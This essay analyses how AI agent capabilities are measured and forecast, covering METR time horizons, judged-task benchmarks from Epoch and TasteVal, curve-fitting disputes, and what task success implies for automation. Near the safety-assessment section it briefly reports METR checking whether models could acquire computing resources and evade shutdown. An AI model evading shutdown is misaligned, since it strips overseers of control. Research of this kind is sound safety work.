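The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added some tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and other, open-ended tasks whose results people have to judge. Across the old and new tasks that are checked automatically, the best models' time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, or grew about tenfold a year.

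On the January suite, METR calculated a doubling time of 4.3 months for models released since 2023 and 2.9 months for models released since 2024. The new figure is between the two, so it is not clear evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down.

It also depends on estimates of how long the hardest tasks would take people. Most of the longest tasks in the January suite already relied on estimated times, and timing people becomes more expensive as tasks grow. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 4 hours to 40 in a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months. If the tasks at the upper end take half as long as METR estimates, the horizon has risen only to 20 hours, and the doubling time is 5.2 months. Progress would still be fast, but the error of 1.6 months would be larger than the difference between 3.6 and 4.3 months.

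In one judged task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Designing evaluations is hard because the designer has to foresee how agents will misread the instructions or exploit the scoring, and faults can go unnoticed for a long time, as they did in SWE-Bench Pro. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These results are easiest to reconcile if the bar is lower than usefulness. For example, a design could be competent but still not be one METR would want to run.

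The ratings show that models improved, but not how fast. Nobody can calculate how many times better "borderline above" is than "clearly below", and two ratings are too few to show whether progress was steady. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

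In another judged task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 had included a task in this area, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which uses a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. METR (2026) describes it as a test of conceptual reasoning. Such tasks have to be scored against people's ratings, because no program can calculate how good an argument is. Their usefulness therefore depends on how well people agree.

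Anthropic measured this kind of agreement when it built TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. For each pair, the model must pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. The researchers' first ratings were almost useless as an answer key, because other researchers agreed with them only 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Having the raters discuss their scores, and keeping only scores they felt confident about, raised agreement to 68%. Anthropic estimates that researchers agree with the finished benchmark's labels 77% of the time.

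A model that scores 77% on TASTE therefore matches a typical researcher, though the same score on a mathematics test would mean it got almost a quarter of the answers wrong. Claude Fable 5 scored 60% at its highest effort setting and 48% at its lowest. With 92 pairs, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so even the higher score is not far above guessing.

### A high average and no passes

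Epoch AI grades models on tasks from its own work. It argues that ordinary benchmarks tend to compare new models with older ones instead of with people, favor work that is easy to grade, and sometimes become targets for training. Epoch therefore graded agents by the standards it applies to human work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The agents had to gather context and use tools, as Epoch's staff do. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

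*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including the two newest. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Their average scores looked much better, with 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 82% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The table shows how much an average score and a pass rate can differ, using two invented agents that each attempt five tasks with a pass mark of 95%.

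| Task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 85% | 100% |
| 3 | 80% | 100% |
| 4 | 80% | 100% |
| 5 | 75% | 10% |
| Average score | **82%** | **82%** |
| Pass rate | **0%** | **80%** |

Agent B finishes four tasks and fails badly at one, while agent A leaves something for a person to fix in every task. Fable 5.2 resembles agent A, with a high average and no passes. How much work such an agent saves depends on what is left to fix. Adding a missing chart label takes a minute, but if the agent has built an article around the wrong finding, a person may have to start again. The same applies to code that passes its tests but that maintainers reject.

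A pass rate of zero can also hide improvement. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65%. If Epoch graded both rounds the same way, Anthropic's model gained 17 points between versions and OpenAI's gained none. Yet both had a pass rate of zero in November. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra either, because the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

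The result also depends on the standard used. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect from a contractor on one task, analyzing a data center, so a company might pay for some work that is "not good enough for an employee."

Epoch's graders also recorded faults that tests would probably miss. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and were poor at identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This preference makes it risky to replace human graders with models. It may also help explain why the models relied on their first attempts, because an agent that can't recognize better work is less likely to revise its own.

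Eleven tasks are too few to estimate the pass rate precisely. If Epoch's 11 October tasks were a random sample of its work, an agent that could meet the standard on 24% of that work would still have a 5% chance of passing none. We also don't know how often employees' own first drafts would meet the standard under the same grading. METR has a comparable figure for human developers, whose code was accepted 68% of the time. A similar figure for Epoch's staff would show how much of the gap comes from strict grading.

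### Research judgment with a measurable result

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests one kind of judgment, research taste, without asking anyone's opinion of the result. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal gives the model a problem, so it measures only the last two skills, by how quickly the model's experiments lead to a good solution.

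In an example that the researchers wrote but didn't use, the problem is to choose training text for a small language model. The text comes from a large collection of unfiltered web pages in nine languages, and the goal is to make the model predict good text in all nine as accurately as possible. The test has four steps:

1. The model under evaluation, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words.
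2. A fixed coding agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results.
3. The Researcher studies the report and designs the next experiment. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on one H100, a processor for training AI models, or until 120 hours have passed.
4. A program scores the chosen solution on test data that the Researcher has never seen.

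Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same job with the same coding agent and the same limits. Each of the eight tasks had at least two experts, who were paid to read up on the field first. The comparison on each task is with the best human attempt, which is a demanding standard even though only a few of the 24 experts attempted each task.

To compare two runs, the researchers take the lower of the two final scores and find when the better run reached it. If the model takes 20 hours to reach the score an expert ends with after 40, the model's compute multiplier is 2. If the model ends lower after 40 hours, at a score the expert reached after 10, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. For models far from the experts' level, the researchers use another model as an intermediate reference.

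Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. The multiplier is a geometric mean over tasks, and results for single tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, so 2.3 doesn't mean that Opus 5.5 is about twice as efficient as an expert on every task. For example, multipliers of 10 on one task and 0.53 on another also have a geometric mean of 2.3. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but limiting the comparison to the other seven barely changed the result.

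The trend depends on the measure. Between 2023 and December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3 months (interval 1.7 to 5 months). But the quality of the final solution relative to the expert's has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant change of pace.

These findings can both be true because scores usually rise quickly at first and then level off. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of their final score after 20 hours and spends another 20 hours on the last 10%. A model whose score is always 11% higher than the expert's matches the expert's final score after 20 hours. Its compute multiplier is 2, but its solution is only 11% better. Time horizons have the same weakness on tasks where length barely affects success.

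People judge how well models design evaluations for METR or write articles for Epoch, whereas TasteVal calculates a score for each solution and uses human results only for comparison. Polished writing can't raise that score, and the same solution would score the same a year later. But every problem needs a clear measure of success, usually one that takes under 10 minutes to calculate. Somebody else has already decided which problem is worth solving and what counts as a better answer, and Mythos 5 had trouble with those decisions on METR's open-ended research task. Opus 5.5 can therefore beat experts on TasteVal and still be borderline at designing evaluations.

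Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the effect of hiding the measure of success. They rewrote four tasks so that the Researcher was told a score existed but not how it was calculated, and couldn't see its scores as it worked.

| Model | Multiplier with the measure visible | Multiplier with the measure hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Both models lost at least half of their efficiency, although with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the measure visible, so the second column probably understates how well the models would compare with people under equal conditions. The newer model was about 8 times as efficient as the older one in the first column and about 9 times in the second, so on this small sample the improvement carried over to the less clearly specified version.

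Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that matched its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Choosing what to measure is part of research judgment, and the newer model seems to have been better at it. But these tasks still had a fixed score, hidden from the models, and many research decisions have no such score.

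The models also had some of the faults that Epoch noticed. In the runs that the researchers read, the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. None of the 540 model solutions that the researchers had classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' solutions. This shows that TasteVal has so far rewarded skillful use of known methods, and it provides little evidence about invention.

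### What a trend on judged tasks would need

METR's ratings are a year apart, and Epoch's two rounds are about a month apart. For such results to show a trend as firm as the one for automatically checked tasks, an evaluator has to keep everything except the agents the same.

The judges are the hardest part to keep fixed. People who have seen better work may become stricter, and new staff bring their own standards. Suppose judges gave last year's outputs an average of 40 points and give this year's 45. If they regrade last year's outputs and give them 30, their standards have risen by 10 points, and the real improvement is 15 points instead of 5. Evaluators should keep old outputs and mix a sample of them into every new round. Keeping some of the same judges between rounds also helps.

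Judges also shouldn't know which outputs came from a model, or from which one. Staff may grade too strictly if the work could replace their own, or too generously if they admire a new model. Removing names isn't always enough, because models have recognizable styles. An evaluator can ask judges to guess the source of each output and check whether their scores vary with their guesses.

Every round should include human work, graded in the same way as the agents' work. Without it, a pass rate of zero could mean that agents are poor or that hardly anyone meets the standard. Regrading old human work keeps the scale steady, but new attempts are also necessary because people's abilities change as their tools do. TasteVal's experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. This allows a clean comparison with people working alone, but many researchers now work with AI every day.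 At TasteVal's average cost, 24 new expert runs would cost about $220,000.

The evaluation also needs enough tasks. If an agent's scores typically vary by 20 points from one task to another, the average has a standard error of 6 points over 11 tasks and 2 points over 100. Comparing agents on the same tasks reduces the error, but TasteVal's interval is still wide, mostly because it has only eight tasks. More judges per output also help, as the low initial agreement in TASTE suggests. If three judges each spend an hour on every output, a single round with 100 tasks and six models takes 1,800 hours. That is almost a year of one person's work, whereas a program could score the same number of coding runs overnight.

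Finally, the results have to be on a scale that supports a trend. An evaluator could set several standards in advance, such as "usable after an hour's editing", "as good as a contractor's" and "as good as an employee's", and publish the share of outputs that meets each one. If the share that meets the contractor's standard rose from 10% to 20% and then to 35% over three equally spaced rounds, the log-odds would rise by 0.81 and then by 0.77, which is nearly steady progress. To get a doubling time comparable with METR's, the evaluator would also need to know how steeply success on judged work falls as tasks take humans longer. On the labor-market tasks, it hardly fell at all.

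## Extending a trend into a forecast

Nobody has a doubling time for work that people must judge, so forecasts of how agents will do on long tasks start from the trend on tasks that a program can check. The forecaster assumes the time horizon will keep doubling at some rate, chooses a target such as a month of work, and calculates when the trend will reach it. Forecasters disagree about which rate to use, whether it will last, and what a horizon of several months would mean.

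### From a doubling time to a date

The number of doublings between two horizons is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio, so

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon).

Suppose the best agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, about the longest that METR's January 2026 suite can measure reliably. A working month is 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about 3.4 times to reach it. The table uses the seven-month doubling time from METR's 2025 study and the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026.

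| Target | Doublings from 16 hours | At 7 months each | At 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 24 months | 12 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 49 months | 25 months |

For a distant target, an error in the starting horizon changes the forecast less than an error in the growth rate. If the 16-hour starting horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the shift that ErnestScribbler found for a systematic timing error, the forecast is off by 1.2 doublings. That moves the date by 8 months at the slower pace or 4 months at the faster one, no matter how distant the target is. Choosing the wrong pace moves the date by 12 months for a month-long horizon and 24 months for a year-long one.

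The growth rate is uncertain even for a fixed period and task suite. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days for models released since 2023. At those rates, 3.4 doublings take between 12 and 18 months. This range holds only if growth continues as before.

Requiring higher reliability delays the forecast date in the same way that a lower starting horizon does. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon reaches any given task length 2.3 doublings after the 50% horizon does, which is 16 months at the old pace and 8 months at the new one.

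### Steady, faster or accelerating

METR's 2025 study compared an exponential curve with a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises toward infinity at a fixed date. The exponential fit substantially better, with an R² of 0.98. METR also considered an S-curve, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off, and found that any slowdown would be far in the future.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found that growth had already begun to slow in June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

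That comparison favors the S-curve because of how the two curves were fitted. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so errors on the longest horizons count most. Missing a horizon of 162 minutes by 10% adds about 260 to the sum of squared errors, while overestimating GPT-2's two seconds a hundredfold adds only 11. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves aren't directly comparable, and say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

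They also had an explanation for a slowdown. In their account, a model's overall ability is the product of its basic ability and its reasoning ability, each of which follows its own S-curve. Progress looks exponential as long as a new technology takes off before the last one levels off, so sustaining that pace depends on further breakthroughs. This is a reasonable account of the past, but forecasters can't use it to predict when the breakthroughs will stop.

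The S-curve forecast soon proved wrong. Such a curve levels off at twice its midpoint height, and this one had its midpoint in mid-2025, when the best horizons were between an hour and a half and two hours. That implies a ceiling of three to four hours. The analysis left out METR's existing estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which was already above that ceiling at 4 hours 49 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 was then estimated at about 12 hours, and the lower end of its confidence interval, about 5 hours, is also above the ceiling. A version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, still puts the start of the slowdown in the past.

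Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses this case to argue that a trend shouldn't be expected to end now just because it must end eventually. The essay recommends that a forecaster who knows nothing about what drives a trend assume it will last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, a trend that is T years old has an x/(T + x) chance of ending within x years. Counting from 2019, AI's trend was seven years old in 2026, so its chance of ending within two years was 2/9, or 22%. This result depends on the starting date. If the current pace began in early 2024, it had lasted a little over two years when the essay appeared, and the chance of a change within another two years was nearly one half.

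Whether the pace changed in 2024 is a separate dispute. On METR's January suite, horizons doubled every 89 days for models released since 2024, compared with 196 days for the whole period since 2019. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which AI companies expanded rapidly from a small share of their computing. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, it can grow no faster than their total computing power, so the post predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. METR's 3.6-month doubling time shows no sign of that slowdown, although a single rate for a whole period can hide a recent change. Even a temporary speedup would have a lasting effect, because two years of 3.5-month doublings leave horizons about ten times longer than two years of seven-month doublings would.

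The post checked its conclusion against the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose growth also roughly doubled in early 2024. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, suspects that the two measures share a flaw. METR's suite combines very short tasks with much longer ones, and the longer tasks may separate models more sharply. If a model's accuracy on single steps rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate rises by only 5 points on one-step tasks but from 35% to 60% on ten-step tasks. Steady improvement would look like a speed-up once the longer tasks began to determine the score. Epoch's index had a similar change in 2024, when many new reasoning benchmarks appeared just as companies began releasing reasoning models.

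Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. The timing also doesn't fit METR's suite very well, because the very short tasks take people at most 30 seconds and GPT-4 already had a horizon of several minutes in 2023. The argument still shows that agreement between the two measures is weaker confirmation than it seems.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Some forecasters expect each doubling to come sooner than the last. People can work on projects of almost any length, so an AI that matched them in every respect would have no finite time horizon. The horizon has to grow faster than any exponential to get from 16 hours to no limit by some date.

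The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, included this possibility in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). One parameter sets how much progress each doubling takes relative to the one before. A value of 1 means every doubling takes the same amount, and 0.92 means each takes 92% as much as the last. The group measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The table shows a simpler version in calendar time, starting from 16 hours with a first doubling that takes 3.6 months.

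| Each doubling takes | Working month | 125 working years | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As long as the last | 12 months | 50 months | Never |
| 92% as long | 11 months | 31 months | 45 months |
| 85% as long | 10 months | 21 months | 24 months |

The parameter hardly changes the date for a month-long horizon, but it largely determines the date for anything much longer. Thomas Kwa of METR writes in a note that, in the full model, it can move the arrival of the first "automated coder" from 2028 to 2050. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather give up its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The post *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that changing the parameter from 0.92 to 1, with the other settings at their defaults, delays superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045.

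The measurements so far help little in choosing the value. At 0.92, the doubling time halves after about eight doublings, which is roughly how many it takes to get from GPT-4's horizon to 16 hours. METR's data show faster growth over that range, but a single jump in 2024 followed by a steady pace would produce much the same data.

In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss tested this more formally, using the January suite and models up to GPT-5.2. Moss gave each model an ability and each task a difficulty, then tried four curves for how ability rises over time. All four fitted about equally well, but they gave different dates for the 50% horizon:

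| Curve for ability | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
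| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight-line and quadratic forecasts differ by 10 months on the first target and by more than two and a half years on the second. Each interval shows the uncertainty if its curve is right, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve to use.

Kwa replied that including models from 2019 onward should rule out some of the curves. Moss added those models, and all four curves still fitted about equally well, although the bend around 2024 was hard to fit with any smooth curve. Moss and METR's staff also discussed what an 80% horizon means. On the straight-line curve, agents reach an 80% horizon of one month in February 2029 if the horizon is defined by a task of average difficulty for its length, but not until October 2030 if it is defined by a task picked at random, because a few very hard tasks pull down the average success rate. A forecast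 that doesn't state its definition could therefore mean either date, and the two are 20 months apart. Moss at first thought METR used the easier definition, but withdrew the claim after Kwa and Alexander Barry argued that METR's method is closer to the stricter one.

### Does a doubling always mean the same amount of progress?

Lewis has a more basic objection to all of these curves, which is that no scale of AI capability has equal units. The Celsius scale does, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 30. Claims that capability is growing exponentially or leveling off depend on equal units. An earlier post, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, made a similar complaint about looking for speed-ups and turning points in plotted scores.

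On METR's suite, each additional 6 percentage points in overall score corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon, so the same results form a fairly straight line when plotted as scores and an exponential when plotted as hours. If capability were proportional to hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be larger than all the progress in AI before it. Lewis finds this absurd and suggests that the exponential may arise because the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. If so, the logarithm of the horizon would be the better measure of ability, and progress would have been roughly steady.

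The best reply, which Lewis also considers, is that hours are a real unit. Employers pay for labor by the hour, so an agent that can do tasks twice as long may be worth about twice as much, whatever that implies about its intelligence. Lewis partly accepts this but doubts that horizons track economic value closely, and would rather look directly at company revenue and what customers pay for better models.

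A forecast of when agents will complete half of month-long tasks is less vulnerable to the objection than a claim about capability in general, because whether agents complete those tasks doesn't depend on how anyone labels the axis. But extending the trend line to get a date assumes that the doublings beyond 30 hours are no harder than the earlier ones. Fithian found that this kind of assumption fails for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, and nobody has tested it at the lengths the forecasts cover.

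### How earlier forecasts did

In 2025, METR projected that AI models would reach a one-month time horizon in 2030. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon in February 2025, so a seven-month doubling time implied about 3.3 hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released that month, was about 12 hours. Even if growth then slowed to the seven-month rate, the horizon would reach one month in spring 2028. METR's paper also discussed a four-month doubling time based on the newest models, which would have given 8 hours. The seven-month rate was more precise because it drew on six years of data, but most of those data came from a period of slower growth. A forecast using both rates would have given a range of 3.3 to 8 hours, still below METR's estimate but closer to it.

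Forecasts of accelerating growth, by contrast, were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, included a curve that put the 80% horizon at 4 hours by the end of that year, according to a reader in tdko's forum thread. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, was 42 minutes. The reader had predicted the miss in August, when GPT-5 scored 25 minutes. The horizon grew faster in 2025 than its long-run average rate, but that didn't justify assuming the growth rate would keep rising.

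In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He had thought 8-hour time horizons by August 2025 were a real possibility, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes. He then expected horizons to double about every 170 days, reaching two weeks around the start of 2028. By November 2026, METR's doubling time was about 110 days, so the pace he expected looks too slow.

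Part of the trouble was that a few months of data can't determine a growth rate. Greenblatt thought progress might have jumped with o3 in April 2025 and then returned to its historical pace. GPT-5 came out 113 days after o3, and the doubling time calculated from their time horizons on METR's original suite is 204 days, which supports that reading. On the January 2026 suite, it is 137 days, so revising the tasks removed much of the apparent slowdown.

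In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 24-hour horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The longest horizon at the time was about 5 hours, and the long-run pace implied somewhat less than 20 by December. Cotra raised this a little because recent growth might have been faster. By March 5, after the result for Opus 4.6, the forecast already seemed much too low. Of the suite's 19 software tasks with estimated lengths over 8 hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time. Cotra now guessed that the year-end horizon would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

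Cotra's first range was narrow given what anyone knew in January. Starting from 5 hours in late November, 13 months of growth gives 18 hours if the doubling time is seven months and 61 hours if it is 3.6 months. These two plausible rates give a wider range than Cotra's middle 60%, even before adding the uncertainty about the 5 hours. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the faster rate gives about 96 hours by the end of December, which is close to the new guess. It's still a guess, because even a forecast with the right growth rate can't be confirmed without tasks long enough to test it.

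Skeptics have had to revise their views too. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a 2025 post, criticized people for predicting very rapid progress from straight lines on graphs. In 2026 its author added, "It looks like I was wrong!" Doubts about why a trend should continue may be well founded, but they aren't a forecast that it will stop.

### When a long project is many short tasks

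Even a correct forecast of a 167-hour horizon would leave open what such an agent could do. Cotra argues that the concept of a time horizon may start to break down at about this length, because longer tasks are easier to divide into smaller ones. Debugging one failing test is nearly impossible to split among several people, because each step depends on everything learned so far. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, divides a little more easily, although its parts keep affecting one another. A month-long project usually divides well, and a team would finish it sooner by having one person build the checkout page while another builds the inventory system. Projects that take years of labor nearly always consist of smaller ones.

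METR requires a task to be a coherent unit of work, and by that standard many month-long projects are collections of tasks lasting a few days or weeks. Cotra suggests that a hard mathematical conjecture might be a true year-long task, but struggles to think of many others.

If long projects always divided cleanly, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents handing out the pieces and others doing them. But a 50% horizon of 80 hours would not be enough. A six-month project contains about twelve 80-hour pieces, and an agent with a 50% chance on each would complete all twelve about once in 4,000 attempts. With a dependable test for every piece and five independent tries at each, the chance of completing all twelve would rise to 68%. Retries help less in practice, because agents tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks.

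Cotra doubts that dividing a large project into smaller tasks would fully work. People on a large project benefit from an overall understanding that no list of tasks captures, and dividing a six-month project into pieces that don't require that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do. Tom Cunningham, Cotra's colleague at METR, has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to complete it, because that time would stop increasing once the team could divide any extra work among its members.

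According to Kwa's note for METR, an agent with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job alone. METR's suite can't distinguish these cases because none of its tasks involves an extended exchange with a person. According to Redwood Research's post, horizons will probably lose most of their meaning beyond one month at 80% reliability.

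This uncertainty also affects the argument for accelerating growth. If the skills needed for a three-month project are enough for a three-year one, the horizon could rise sharply once it reaches three months, even if the agent improves little after that. Greenblatt believes people's skills become general in this way at a task length of around a few months, and that AI's will do so at a longer task length. He therefore gave only a 10% to 15% chance that acceleration would double the average pace before agents reached a month at 80% reliability. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave about 35%.

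### Six months ahead in a safety assessment

An easier question for a safety assessment is how capable models could become before the next assessment. In November 2025, METR considered this question for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It asked whether six more months of development could produce models that made AI researchers more than ten times faster, or that could acquire computing resources and evade shutdown.

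METR resampled its data many times. From each resample, it estimated how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had grown and extended that rate from the horizon of the new model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It moved the starting point back 60 days in case OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally before the release. For each future date, METR's worst case was the projection that only 2.5% of the resamples exceeded. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR thought most reasonable variations of the method would stay below 20 hours.

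Agents at that limit would still fail at least half the time on tasks such as rebuilding a Flash game by playing it. METR judged that such agents would need too much supervision to make researchers ten times faster. If reviewing and correcting an agent's code takes a tenth of the time needed to write it by hand, the speed-up can't exceed tenfold. METR also expected agents to do worse in real settings than on its tests, and concluded that the risk was low unless the trend changed.

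Over so short a period, the starting level matters more than the growth rate. Six months of growth multiplies the horizon by 1.8 at the old pace and 3.2 at the new one, while the confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 to 350 minutes, a factor of almost five. With the error factor of 2.3 used earlier, uncertainty about the starting level is larger than the gap between the two projections for about the first nine months. The shape of the curve hardly matters over this period, so a short forecast is much safer than using the trend to predict an automated coder.

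The margin was still thin. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, above the projection's worst case for April, though a later correction lowered it to 12. The projection covered only OpenAI, and its limit held for OpenAI's models, since GPT-5.2's horizon was about half as long as Opus 4.6's. But the result shows that a limit based on one company's past models is a poor guide to the industry. METR had also relied on OpenAI's assurances about its training and internal evidence, and warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing could break the trend.

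### Different forecasts from the same evidence

The AI Futures Project's 2026 revisions show how much a forecast can depend on things other than the trend. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he had also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon such a system would need, from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that judgment alone brings the date forward by about six months.

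By August, the group was looking for alternatives. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagree strongly about acceleration. The group added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers, and preferred the forecast based on programmer speedup. As the group had noted in 2025, revenue has the same weakness as horizons, because it's unclear how much revenue would mark the arrival of human-level AI.

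On November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI's help with research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), responded within days. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company with this system would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

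Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from the same report that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. For that to happen, better models have to speed up research enough to produce the next improvement even sooner, without relying on more computing power.

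If AI doubles the speed of research and the speedup stays at two, the doubling time halves once and growth remains exponential. If each improvement in the models also shortens the wait for the next one, the AI Futures parameter is below 1 and the forecast dates move much earlier. A measured doubling of the pace is consistent with both cases, and METR's time horizons aren't yet enough to distinguish them.

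## Inferring automation and faster research from task success

Suppose agents complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person a day. We would need four further premises to conclude either that they could take over a job made up of such tasks or that they have doubled the speed of research.

| Premise | For "agents can take over this job" | For "research runs twice as fast" |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks resemble the work | They cover nearly everything the job includes | They include the work that limits progress |
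| Failures are cheap to spot | Nobody needs to check every result | Checking takes much less time than doing the work |
| The remaining steps don't hold everything up | Agents can do those steps too | Experiments, reviews and decisions keep pace |
| The cost is acceptable | Agents and their supervision cost less than wages | The money wouldn't buy more progress elsewhere |

An average success rate doesn't show whether the tasks cover the whole job. If agents can do 19 of the 20 kinds of task in a job but can't calm angry customers, the employer still needs a person. In research, OpenAI's 46% success rate covers only tasks its staff chose to delegate, and agents remain weaker at work that people have to judge.

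### How checking changes the time saved

Consider a task that takes a person eight hours. An agent attempts it, the person spends an hour checking the result, and if the attempt failed, the person does the whole task by hand. With a success rate of p, a checking time of c and a time by hand of T, the person's average time per task is

c + (1 − p) × T.

If a task takes a person eight hours, checking the agent's work takes one hour, and the person redoes the task when the agent fails, then at 50% success the person spends an average of 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 hours per task. Delegating saves three hours, or 38% of the person's time, even though the agent completes only half of the tasks. If checking takes three hours, the average rises to seven hours and the saving falls to one. Delegating saves time on average only if checking takes less time than the success rate multiplied by the time the person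 needs to do the task, which is four hours in this example.

These figures hold only if the check catches every failure. If a one-hour check instead misses one failure in five, the person redoes only 40% of the tasks and averages 4.2 hours per task overall, which looks like an improvement. But 10% of the tasks contain an unnoticed fault. If each fault later takes 40 hours to fix, that adds an average of four hours per task.

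| Check | Checking | Redoing failures | Later repairs | Total | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour, catches everything | 1 h | 4 h | 0 | 5 h | 3 h |
| Three hours, catches everything | 3 h | 4 h | 0 | 7 h | 1 h |
| One hour, misses a fifth of failures | 1 h | 3.2 h | 4 h | 8.2 h | −0.2 h |

The three-hour check is the better choice if a missed fault wastes more than 28 hours. A company that tracks only the time spent on each task would always choose the careless check.

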